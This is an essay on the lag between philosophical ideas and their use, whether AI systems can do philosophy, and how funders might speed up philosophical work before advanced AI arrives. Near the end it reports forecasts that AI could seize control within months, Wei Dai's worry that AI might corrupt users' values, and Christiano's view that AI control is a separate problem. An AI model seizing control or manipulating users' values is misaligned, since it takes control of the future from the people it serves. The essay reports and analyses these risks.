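Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that are organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where research teams are very small. Philosophers mostly work alone, so fewer collaborators remain to defend a philosopher's position after her death. But philosophers can seldom prove a famous professor wrong, so an eminent living philosopher might discourage outsiders even more than an eminent living scientist does. If outsiders' reluctance to enter a field is the main obstacle, a funder could pay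 people from neighbouring subjects to enter it while its leading figures are still alive.

### From a book to a cage

The table below gives some well-known cases in which people outside academic philosophy acted on an idea that philosophers had defended.

| Idea | Later use | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Bentham on animal suffering (1789) | European ban on battery cages in force (2012) | 223 years |
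| Peter Singer, *Animal Liberation* (1975) | The same ban (2012) | 37 years |
| Peter Singer, "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) | Giving What We Can (2009) | 37 years |
| Amartya Sen's lecture on capabilities (1979) | Human Development Index (1990) | 11 years |
| Amanda Askell and colleagues on helpful, honest and harmless AI (2021) | Anthropic's first published constitution for its AI model Claude (2023) | 2 years |

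All the dates are right, but the lags are much less certain than they look. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham wrote that the question about animals was whether they could suffer, not whether they could reason or talk. Europe banned battery cages 223 years later. But Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and counting that as the first use would reduce the lag to 33 years.

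The lag for Singer's ideas also depends on the end point chosen. The European Union adopted its directive on laying hens in 1999, 24 years after *Animal Liberation*. It gave farmers until January 2012 to replace their cages, and 13 of the 27 member states had not fully complied by then. The directive also allows "enriched" cages, which have more space, a nest and a perch, so it achieves far less than Singer wanted.

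It is hard to say how much of this Singer caused. The campaigner Ruth Harrison had described factory farming in *Animal Machines* in 1964. The next year, a British government committee recommended that farm animals have enough room to turn round, groom themselves and stretch their limbs. Singer used Harrison's book when he wrote his own. He gave the movement better arguments and many recruits, but people would have campaigned against cages without him.

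Philosophical arguments about meat can change behaviour in the short term. In 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer published an experiment in which 1,332 students read and discussed an article on either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. The share of larger campus food purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. This is much better evidence of cause and effect than any historical case, but it covers only students' food purchases over a short period, and changing the law requires far more than that.

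Singer's article on famine has a clearer connection to its use. He argued that someone who would ruin her clothes to save a child from drowning in a pond has no good reason to let a distant child die when a donation could prevent it. In 2009 Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher influenced by the article, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. It began with 23 members, so the 37-year figure is only the time until the idea was used on a very small scale.

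#### A number to rival national income

Sen's lecture, "Equality of What?", argued that a just society should care about people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. Ten years later his old friend Mahbub ul Haq, an economist at the United Nations Development Programme, was preparing a report on human development and wanted one number that could compete with national income for politicians' attention. Sen thought a single number would be too crude, but Haq persuaded him, and Sen helped design it.

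In its original form, the index was

HDI = 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃)/3,

where the three *d*s are a country's shortfalls in life expectancy, adult literacy and income (on a logarithmic scale). A shortfall of 0 means that the country matches the best value on the scale, and 1 means that it matches the worst. A country with shortfalls of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 scores 0.7.

This is probably the best case of a philosophical idea entering policy, because Haq asked Sen for help directly. Even so, in 1979, the year of Sen's lecture, the economist Morris David Morris had published a similar index that combined literacy, infant mortality and life expectancy and did not depend on the theory of capabilities. Without Sen, the United Nations might well have published such an index, though perhaps with a weaker rationale and less influence.

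#### Constitutions for AI models

AI companies have been the fastest to use philosophers' ideas. In December 2021 Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy, and her colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. In May 2023 Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, a list of principles it used in training. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a long essay written mainly by Askell, with large parts by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The essay sets a few absolute prohibitions but otherwise relies more on good judgment than on rules.

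Two years is a fair figure for ideas that people at the company developed for its own use, but the older ideas behind them took far longer. The lag is more than 2,300 years if measured from Aristotle, who thought that good judgment could not be reduced to rules, and 68 years if measured from Anscombe's 1958 attack on rule-based ethics. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* mentions Kant, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service as sources for Claude's constitution.

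A company that trains a model on a document uses it directly, whereas a law needs inspectors and courts to enforce it. But outsiders cannot easily tell how differently the model would behave if engineers had written the document without philosophers. The Week also reports a suspicion of "ethics-washing", meaning that companies hire philosophers partly to look responsible. A published constitution is therefore weaker evidence of philosophical influence than a comparison of models trained with and without it would be.

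### The ideas nobody used

The table includes only ideas that succeeded, so its lags are misleading even where the causes are clear. An idea that nobody has used has no uptake lag and therefore cannot raise the average.

Suppose philosophers published ten useful ideas in 1990. Three come into use after 10, 20 and 30 years, two more will do so after 60 and 100 years, and the other five never will. Someone who studies them in 2026 can see only the first three in use, and will calculate an average lag of 20 years. The true average for the five that eventually come into use is 44 years, and the other five have no lag to measure. The problem is worst for recent ideas, because any idea from 2021 that people already use must have a lag of five years or less.

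A better study would start with a list of ideas, chosen without knowing what became of them, and follow them all. For example, a researcher could take every policy proposal in one ethics journal from 1985 and look for it in later laws and official guidelines. This would show what share of the proposals came into use and how long they took. It would still be hard to prove that a law came from the article and not from a campaign that reached the same conclusion independently.

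Science has better records of this delay, because inventors have to list earlier work in their patents. In "The Dual Frontier" (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked American patents to the research papers they cite. When a patent cited a paper directly, the typical gap was about seven years, and it was longer when the connection ran through other papers. But a patent shows only that somebody thinks an invention might be useful. The economist James Adams found in 1990 that academic science took roughly 20 years to affect productivity in industry.

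Sen's 11 years and Singer's 37 lie on either side of that second figure, so philosophy may not be unusually slow when its ideas do get used. But this compares a few famous successes with averages for whole industries. The influence of philosophy is also much harder to trace than that of chemistry, partly because a directive on hens doesn't contain a list of references.

### What makes the lag shorter

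The quickest cases began with an institution that already wanted an answer. Haq needed a measure to rival national income, and Anthropic needed to tell its model how to behave. Congress had told the commission behind the Belmont Report to identify ethical principles. "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" argued in 1972 that people in rich countries should give away much of what they earned, but no institution was waiting for that argument.

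It also helps if the philosopher is close to the people who decide. In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on fertility treatment and embryo research. In 1984 the committee proposed a ban on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, and Parliament made this law in 1990. An American advisory board had proposed the same limit in 1979, but no legislature was ready to act on it.

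Warnock's limit was also easy to apply. She accepted that the exact number was open to argument, but thought the law needed one that everyone could understand. Giving What We Can replaced Singer's open-ended demand with a pledge of a tenth of one's income, and the directive on hens required at least 750 square centimetres per bird in the new cages. Newspapers could rank countries by Sen's theory only once they had Haq's index. In each case the formula left out much of the philosophy. Sen's original worry was reasonable, because a country's score doesn't measure whether its people can vote or speak freely.

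Funders can pay to second philosophers to ministries, support people who turn theories into draft rules, and keep a few specialists working on a subject before anyone asks for advice, as donors did in bioethics. This would cost far less than doubling the number of philosophers. It may also do more to get ideas used sooner, because producing an idea is often a small part of the delay.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an idea takes 5 years to work out, 15 to become well known among philosophers and another 15 to become law. If a field doubles its researchers and λ is 0.75, the first stage shrinks to about 3 years and the total falls from 35 years to about 33. If a larger literature makes it harder for any one idea to get noticed, the second stage could grow and cancel the gain.

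The last stage depends mostly on things philosophers do not control. Campaigners persuaded shoppers and politicians to care about hens, and farmers won twelve years to write off their old cages. A foundation can fund campaigners, but their opponents also have money, and a government that is losing popularity may avoid new rules that raise food prices. Funders also cannot control when a scandal such as the Tuskegee study becomes public.

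Some ideas are not put to use until a new generation is old enough to act on them. Toby Ord was born in 1979, seven years after Singer's article appeared. Before he could act on its argument, he had to grow up, study philosophy and find colleagues who wanted to do the same. A funder can pay for more students to read such an article, but most of those who go on to run a charity or a government department will do so only decades later.

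## Could AI systems supply the extra philosophical work?

A full-time philosopher costs about $130,000 a year in salary alone, and training one takes most of a decade. An AI system can draft a philosophy paper in minutes. If the drafts were good enough, a funder could add as much philosophical work as American departments now produce and spend far less than the $200 million or more a year that new researchers would cost.

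AI systems have already done something like this in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with 337 results on open problems. Weinberg reported in *Those OpenAI Math Results* (2026) that the average result took about three hours of computing. Twelve days after the release, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), a version in Lean, a computer language for checking proofs, followed the next day. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so mathematicians can know that a theorem is true before any of them understands why.

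Philosophers can rarely check a conclusion in this way. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros give an example of an argument that a simple program could handle. Its premises are that a physical duplicate of a conscious person could lack consciousness, and that if this is possible, a certain kind of materialism is false. A computer can confirm that the conclusion follows from these premises, but it can't confirm that such a duplicate is possible, which is the part philosophers argue about.

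Clay and Ontiveros are building a system called Pensatura, which they hope will provide "philosophy on demand" to people with decisions to make. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes a working prototype. It records each argument's premises and how they are supposed to support the conclusion, and it uses Lean to check arguments it has translated into logic. This should catch a lot of bad reasoning, but somebody still has to decide which premises to believe.

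Philosophers can check more of their work in the formal parts of their subject. David Strohmaier, who works on both philosophy and AI at Cambridge, expects AI to do best in areas such as decision theory and the mathematical study of belief. AI agents could translate thousands of published theories into logic and search for counterexamples, which are often much easier to check than to find. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, adds that a question in metaphysics may depend on a point about language or physics, and that AI systems can follow such connections through far more literature than a person could read. But he notes that there was still no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem.

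An AI system could probably find a result like Arrow's theorem today, and the proof-checking program Lean could verify it. But the proof would not settle which of Arrow's conditions to give up.

### Reasons for optimism

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI may get further than this. Philosophy needs few experiments, so AI systems wouldn't have to wait for laboratories. A world with advanced AI would also have an enormous amount of machine labour for inventing better ways to do philosophy.

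The third reason is an analogy with people, who seem to know many things that nobody can verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago complete with fossils and false memories. Evolution selected people for having children, and their ability to do philosophy was a side effect. Engineers who aimed directly at philosophical ability might therefore do better.

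Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, but does not say when. The analogy supports a weaker conclusion, because it works best for claims that nearly everyone already accepts, and an AI system that only agreed with those would add nothing. On the big questions in the PhilPapers Survey, philosophers are so divided that many of them must be wrong, and nobody can identify the faculty that engineers should copy.

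### Graders that improve in steps

Bentham's Bulldog's first proposal starts from the idea that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. A doctoral student can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is very good without being able to match him. So human philosophers would grade the work of AI systems, and engineers would use the grades to train systems somewhat better at philosophy than the graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. At every stage, the graders would mark the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion.

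The weak point is the graders, who may reward work that is only more convincing. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of choosing systems that really are better philosophers, the chance that ten generations in a row choose well is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. A philosophy program that had gone wrong might look better with every generation, instead of starting to lose games as a chess program would.

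Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of AI systems and trusting them where they agree. Agreement is good evidence only if the systems make their mistakes independently, as Condorcet's theorem about majorities assumes. AI companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models could easily share an error. The systems might also never agree. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that a perfect follower of Kant and a perfect utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case better reasoning would not settle which is right.

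There is some evidence that AI graders are improving. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tests how well models judge philosophical arguments, and finds that newer and larger models usually do better. For instance, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 beat Claude Opus 3. Newer models could have been worse critics, because companies also train models to please their users. The result is encouraging for the first few steps of the plan. But the later steps depend on models judging better than whoever supplied the ratings, and a test that compares models with those ratings can't show that they do.

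### Trusting whatever works elsewhere

The second proposal comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he expected AI to extend expert advice to subjects without a firm consensus, including history, foreign affairs and philosophy. As Bentham's Bulldog describes Shulman's plan for philosophy, engineers would build several highly capable AI systems that reason in different ways. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general principles. People would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put the philosophical questions to the system that did best.

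This plan avoids the main problem with graders because it picks winners by checking the facts. But a way of reasoning can work well on one kind of question and badly on another. A preference for simple theories helps in physics, where experiments soon expose a theory that is too simple. Ethics has no such experiments, so intuitions about cases may be the only sign that a moral theory is too simple.

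A harder case arises when two systems score equally on the test. Two systems might reason identically except that one trusts the common intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and the other dismisses it as a bias. They would make the same weather forecasts and prove the same theorems, so the plan would give no reason to prefer either one's ethics.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the two kinds of question may need different reasoning, but thinks the plan gets about as close to the right answers as anyone can. A commenter on Forethought's site saw no reason to believe that. Even so, the plan could help rule out some systems, because one that is overconfident in its forecasts or ignores evidence against its theories probably shouldn't advise anyone on ethics.

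Another comment on the same site predicts that a superintelligent AI will reject moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. It also predicts that philosophers who are moral realists will refuse to listen to the AI. They might be right to refuse if the AI's record in physics were their only reason to trust it.

### How good is AI at philosophy now?

Bentham's Bulldog judged in July 2026 that AI models answered philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students or professional philosophers. That was a personal impression, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

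The following month, the highly selective journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude. The philosopher Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and edited the text. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a doctoral student. Publication there is a higher standard than Bentham's Bulldog's estimate suggests, but it wasn't a fair test. Linacre (2026) says in *Philosophically speaking* that the journal knew how Goldstein had produced the article and published it partly to start a debate. The idea was also Goldstein's, and finding a good idea is often the hardest part of philosophy.

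Controlled comparisons tell a mixed story. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examined a test in which models write essays on moral problems and get marks for covering the points on a philosopher's marking scheme. Small models had scored only 53.5 to 58.4 per cent. But the models had written essays while the philosophers had written marking schemes, so the study gave both the same task. For each of 100 cases, a model wrote its own scheme, and another AI model judged how much of the philosopher's scheme it covered:

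| Models | Share of the philosophers' points covered |
|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 83.6 to 89.0 per cent |
| Four small models | 81.2 to 86.2 per cent |

The study concludes that the difference between models and experts on this task is negligible. It measures whether a model notices the considerations a philosopher would notice, not how good or persuasive its arguments are. The second row is a reason for caution, because the small models did almost as well as the frontier models despite being far weaker at most things. Either the task is easy or the AI judge was generous. A model can also cover all the considerations without weighing them against one another, which is harder.

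In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tried to test reasoning more directly. They asked twelve frontier models to take a moral principle, identify what mattered in a situation and set out the steps to a verdict. A high score would not prove that a model reasons well, because it might come partly from skill at laying out arguments in a familiar form.

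The study that relied most on human judgment was small. Yibo Meng and colleagues asked 16 philosophy scholars to rate anonymous answers to philosophical questions and interviewed them from 2023 to 2025. As the participants got to know AI better, they gave it more credit for formal skill but became stricter about what counted as real philosophical thinking (Weinberg 2026, *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*). They may have learned what the AI's work lacked, or they may have changed their standards so that it would still fall short. The study can't distinguish these explanations, but it suggests that philosophers who grade AI should set their standards before they see the work.

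A better test of whole papers is under way. The *AI Philosophy Competition* invited essays written mainly by AI, each with a report on how it was produced. Its judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January. In *A Request from an AI*, Weinberg (2026) reports that an AI agent calling itself Clips wrote to him because it had an essay to submit but lacked the human custodian the rules require. The judges will assess the essays' quality, but they won't have essays by people to compare them with.

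### Who would read it all?

Even if some AI papers are excellent, somebody has to find them. Suppose a draft costs $10 to produce, and two referees each spend eight hours on it. At a salary of $130,000 for 2,000 hours a year, their time costs $1,040. The cost of each good paper then depends almost entirely on how many of the drafts are good:

| Share of drafts that are good | Cost per good paper |
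|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,050,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $105,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $10,500 |

If a human researcher writes two good papers a year, each paper costs about $65,000 before refereeing. With these invented numbers, AI is cheaper only if more than about one draft in sixty is good. Reliable grading would save far more money than cheaper drafts. Making the drafts free would reduce the costs in the table by less than 1 per cent, but an AI grader that could throw out nine drafts in ten without losing any good ones would cut the cost in the middle row to about $11,400.

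Academic journals are already short of people to review submissions. *Time for Slow Philosophy* describes a journal where more than 40 per cent of recent submissions had been written in large part or entirely by AI. Of the most heavily AI-generated papers, 3.2 per cent got an invitation to revise and resubmit, about a third of the rate for other papers. If the decisions are independent, an author who sends out thirty such papers has a 62 per cent chance of at least one invitation, compared with about 10 per cent for someone who submits a single paper she wrote herself. Submitting in bulk therefore helps the author but makes more work for editors and referees, who also have to deal with the unsuccessful papers.

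Philosophers already use AI in their writing to some extent. Noichl (2026) based the estimate in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* on a detection program set to wrongly flag about 1 per cent of material from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predates ChatGPT. The program can't reliably distinguish AI writing from AI editing or translation, so the 12 per cent probably includes papers in which AI only corrected the English. He also found that philosophy's online archives are filling up with AI-generated text. Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*, received a batch of AI-generated papers with false university affiliations and suspected that somebody was testing the journal's defences (Daily Nous, *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals*).

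Archives have begun to limit submissions. In October 2026 arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers, limited each person to two submissions a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and Times Higher Education reported that they still rose to 42,152 in October. The limit doesn't restrict how many people can submit, and almost no philosopher writes more than two papers a month anyway. SocArXiv, an archive for social science, paused most submissions about AI for 90 days, according to its director, Philip Cohen.

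*Philosophy & Public Affairs* went further and banned AI-authored work within weeks of publishing Goldstein's article. Its new policy says that journals serve both to spread knowledge and to identify talented researchers, and that there are few other ways to identify them (Daily Nous, *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*). Eric Schwitzgebel supports such bans because an expert who spends months on a paper must think the idea deserves the time, which is some evidence that it also deserves readers' attention. He argues that a paper generated in minutes lacks this evidence (Daily Nous, *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*). But a contributor to Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) argued that journals should publish good AI work, because a paper is valuable for the understanding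 it gives its readers, whoever wrote it.

Schwitzgebel's argument is sound as long as readers have no better way to choose, but it would lose its force if AI graders became trustworthy. They aren't yet a proven substitute for referees. At the management journal *Organization Science*, more than 30 per cent of referees' reports involve some AI, and its editors found these reports harder to read and less useful (WashU, *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, 2026). Philosophy journals have received AI-written reports too. Editors of *Mind*, *Ethics* and several other leading journals plan to discuss a common response in New York in April 2027 (Weinberg, *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, 2026).

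AI could also help people read. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts were impossible to read without AI help, but that there was a lot to learn from them. Philosophers who rely on a summary, unlike mathematicians, have no checked proof to fall back on, so they have to trust that the summary hasn't left out the doubtful premise. Researchers in a field can also still attend to only so many ideas at once.

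### What philosophers would be for

If AI did most of the writing, grading its arguments would be the most urgent job for people. It need not be expensive. If five philosophers each graded 1,000 arguments and spent an hour on each one, the work would cost about $325,000. It would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's working time. Engineers could use the results to test every new model. The money would be wasted if the philosophers marked down conclusions they disliked, so they would have to grade without knowing who or what had written each argument, and the arguments would have to include strong ones for views they reject.

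Somebody also has to choose the questions. An AI system could defend a thousand theories of free will, but picking out the few worth reading takes some knowledge of what people care about. Much of the best work in medical ethics began with a doctor or an official who had to make a decision, and philosophers who work alongside such people will often hear of new problems before anyone has written them down.

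Some philosophers think that having AI write philosophy misses the point of doing it. Dan Kaufman argued along these lines on Leiter Reports, and a reader added that working something out for oneself may be more valuable than any gain in efficiency. This objection matters little to a funder who wants better hospital rules. But if she wants more people to understand what makes a life go well, AI can't do all of the work, because those people have to do some of the thinking themselves.

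People learn to recognise a good argument largely by trying to write one and having others criticise it. Some doctoral students already use AI to write their dissertations. If most of them did, universities could have very few people qualified to assess the large amount of philosophy being produced.

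## Would doubling the effort matter within ten years?

If a funder starts now and wants extra philosophical work to have an effect by the end of 2036, the research itself must be done in much less than ten years. It takes time to turn money into researchers, and more time for their ideas to win acceptance.

### A ten-year example

Assume that a field produces one unit of new ideas a year. Funders double its number of full-time researchers at an even pace over three years, then keep the number steady. Philosophers take five years to accept each idea, so only ideas from the first five years can be accepted within ten. Without the extra money, the field would produce five units in those first five years.

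With the extra money, the rate of new ideas after *t* years is (1 + *t*/3)^λ until the end of the third year and 2^λ from then on, where λ is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to researchers. Over the first five years this adds up to

3 × (2^(λ+1) − 1)/(λ + 1) + 2 × 2^λ.

The first term covers the three years of growth, and the second covers two years at full strength.

| λ | Accepted by the deadline, no extra money | Accepted by the deadline, effort doubled | Increase |
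|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8.5 | 70 per cent |
| 0.75 | 5 | 7.4 | 48 per cent |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 30 per cent |

Even if the number of new ideas rises in proportion to the number of researchers, the gain is 70 per cent rather than 100, because the field is still growing for most of the five years.

These figures are probably too high. Five years is a short acceptance lag for philosophy, where discussion of an author often peaks 15 to 20 years after their famous work appears. With a lag of ten years, none of the extra ideas would be accepted by 2036. Readers also have limited attention, so accepted ideas may not rise in proportion to new ones. If the elasticity is 0.7, the 48 per cent in the middle row falls to 31 per cent. Laws and company policies may take years longer to reflect an idea that philosophers have accepted.

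Extra money would have no effect on which ideas philosophers accept within five years, because everything they will accept by 2031 is already in print or in draft.

Training new philosophers is also too slow. A doctorate takes about seven years, so a student who starts in 2027 will finish around 2034, and philosophers will accept her first ideas around 2039. The whole gain therefore has to come from people who already have doctorates. The United States may have just enough of them to double the effort, but a funder would have to hire nearly all the recent graduates in temporary academic jobs or release many professors from teaching.

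### How long is there?

In the autumn of 2026, forecasters began to expect advanced AI much sooner. METR, which tests AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, a system that an AI company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Earlier in the year, the one of them who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

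Others have moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could seize control within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, describes experts who think superintelligence may come as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

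In the spring, a large panel of experts gave much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that can outperform nine in ten professionals on nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The typical expert saw an 80 per cent chance of this agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

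The table applies the assumptions of the ten-year example to these dates, counting from the end of 2026, with a λ of 0.75.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Extra accepted ideas by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | None |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | None |
| Expert panel, one in four chance | AGI | 2039 | 56 per cent |
| Superforecasters, median | AGI | 2047 | 62 per cent |
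| Expert panel, median | AGI | 2050 | 63 per cent |

The forecasts are for different events, and none of those events marks exactly when philosophers have to be ready. People may make some important decisions before AGI exists and may be able to put off others until long after.

Recent progress gives good reason to take the earlier dates seriously. The same panel predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage software tasks of three to four hours with 80 per cent reliability, but one model had already reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Eighteen months is a short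 test for forecasts that reach to 2050, but the results are a reason not to plan only for the late dates.

The date when superintelligence arrives can also change. The AI Futures Project recommends a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay it from 2030 to 2040. In the ten-year example, doubling the effort achieves nothing by 2030. Delaying the deadline until 2040 without hiring anyone would let philosophers accept nine units of new ideas, and doing both would raise that to 14. If a funder expects AI to arrive very soon and can help bring about a delay, she therefore gains far more from the delay than from extra philosophers.

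### A hundred people on one question

Most philosophical questions have so few researchers that a funder can cheaply multiply the effort on one of them. If 20 people study a question full-time and a funder adds 100 more, effort rises sixfold. With a λ of 0.5, the question then gets √6, or about 2.4, times as many new ideas a year. Doubling the effort across all of philosophy would give that question only 1.4 times as many. The 100 added researchers would cost about $13 million a year in salaries, a small fraction of the cost of a general doubling.

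If the 100 people join evenly over three years, work on the question produces about 10.4 years' worth of ideas in five years, more than twice the usual amount, even with the lowest λ in the first table.

If all questions matter equally, spreading new researchers evenly produces more than concentrating them on one question. If American philosophy consisted of 80 questions with 20 researchers each, spreading the 100 newcomers evenly would raise the output of every question by about 3 per cent, for a total gain of about 2.5 times one question's previous output. Putting all 100 on one question would add only about 1.4 times that question's previous output, because the newcomers would get in one another's way. Concentration is therefore better only if the chosen question is at least 1.7 times as important as the average one.

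A funder with a deadline will often find that some questions matter much more than others, because much of philosophy concerns historical texts or puzzles that nobody needs to solve by 2036. If only eight of the 80 questions bear on decisions people will make by then, and the funder picks one of the eight, putting all the money into that question does about six times as much good as spreading it across all 80.

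But she may pick the wrong question. Suppose five neglected questions look urgent and only one will turn out to matter. Adding 20 researchers to each would double the effort on all five, guaranteeing 41 per cent more ideas on the one that matters. Putting all 100 on a single question would give 145 per cent more if she chose correctly and nothing useful otherwise. She should concentrate them only if her chance of choosing correctly is above about 29 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess.

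Sudden growth can also lower λ. If λ were 0.2, the average from studies of economic growth, a sixfold increase would produce only 43 per cent more ideas.

Another danger is a shortage of critics. If one foundation pays 100 of the 120 people who understand a question, most of those who could tell that the work is going badly would risk their income by saying so. The 100 may also share the assumptions that led the foundation to choose them. A funder could reduce this risk by reserving some money for people who think the question is confused or unimportant, and by letting someone else choose those people.

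The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was a small version of this. The *FHI Final Report* describes how the institute brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to study humanity's long-term prospects, and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. It says academic funders prefer work with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear home in one discipline. The institute began with none of these and needed a private donor, James Martin, to get started. According to *the misfit prodigy*, the institute closed in April 2024 after 19 years, blaming "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's philosophy faculty. A group set up to avoid a profession's usual incentives may still depend on that profession to survive.

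### Do the hard questions have a deadline?

The institute's founder, Nick Bostrom, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) for what he called "philosophy with a deadline". He reasoned that the value of a discovery is the value of having the answer sooner than we otherwise would, not the value of the answer itself. He quoted a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't, as the reading guide *Superintelligence 29* recounts.

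Suppose an answer is worth one unit for each year that people have it. If a philosopher finds it in 2030 and somebody else would have found it in 2033, her work is worth three units, however deep the problem is. But if a government will make a permanent decision in 2031, having the answer by then could change that decision. Bostrom therefore wanted people to work on urgent problems and leave many of the eternal ones to successors, human or machine, who would be better at them. He also favoured projects where extra effort makes a large difference and whose results would be good on many moral views.

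Bostrom's argument about timing is sound, but it is hard to sort questions into urgent and eternal. The relation between mind and body is one of the oldest problems in philosophy, and it has become urgent because companies are building systems that might be conscious. Postponing old questions also helps only if the people who drop them can do useful work on the new ones. A specialist in medieval logic may not be much help with AI policy. One commenter on the guide disagreed with Bostrom completely, arguing that philosophy lags behind every other subject and that an ideal ruler would slow down science until philosophy caught up.

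The computer scientist Wei Dai has made the best-known case for this worry. His post *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* claims that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and that every way of doing so could easily fail. People could solve the problems first and build the answers into AI, but they would probably run out of time. They could work out what makes philosophical reasoning good and teach that to AI, but this is also an unsolved philosophical problem. They could train AI to imitate human philosophers, but human philosophers are not very reliable. They could stop most technological progress and think for thousands of years, but it would be hard to get everyone to agree to that. Or they could build obedient AI systems and hope that enough users care about getting philosophy right, and that the systems don't corrupt their users'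 values in the meantime.

Dai accepts that people might get lucky and that reasonably good answers might be easy to find, but he thinks it fairly likely that the work will take at least a hundred years. If so, his argument gives little support to doubling the number of philosophers. In the ten-year example with a λ of 0.75, doubling adds 2.4 years' worth of ideas at the old rate, or 2.4 per cent of a century's work. The natural conclusion is to slow down AI, and Dai favours a pause.

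Christiano has replied to Dai several times, including in the comments under Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), a blog post about teaching human values to AI. There, Dai predicted that moral philosophy would be one of the last activities to benefit from AI, because AI helps first with what people understand mathematically, such as chess and proofs. Christiano tentatively thought that the total harm from philosophical mistakes would be "modest over the next subjective century". He agreed that philosophical ignorance could do great harm in some decisions, such as weighing haste against the risk of extinction. But he thought that developers did not need to settle such questions before building AI, and that keeping AI under control was a separate problem. Elsewhere he guessed that failures of control would reduce the value of the future by 10 to 20 per cent and gaps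 in philosophical understanding by much less, though he stressed that he had made the numbers up.

Dai's prediction has held up fairly well so far, since AI has done far more for mathematics than for philosophy. But that supports only part of his argument, because AI could be slow to help with philosophy even if philosophical mistakes did little harm.

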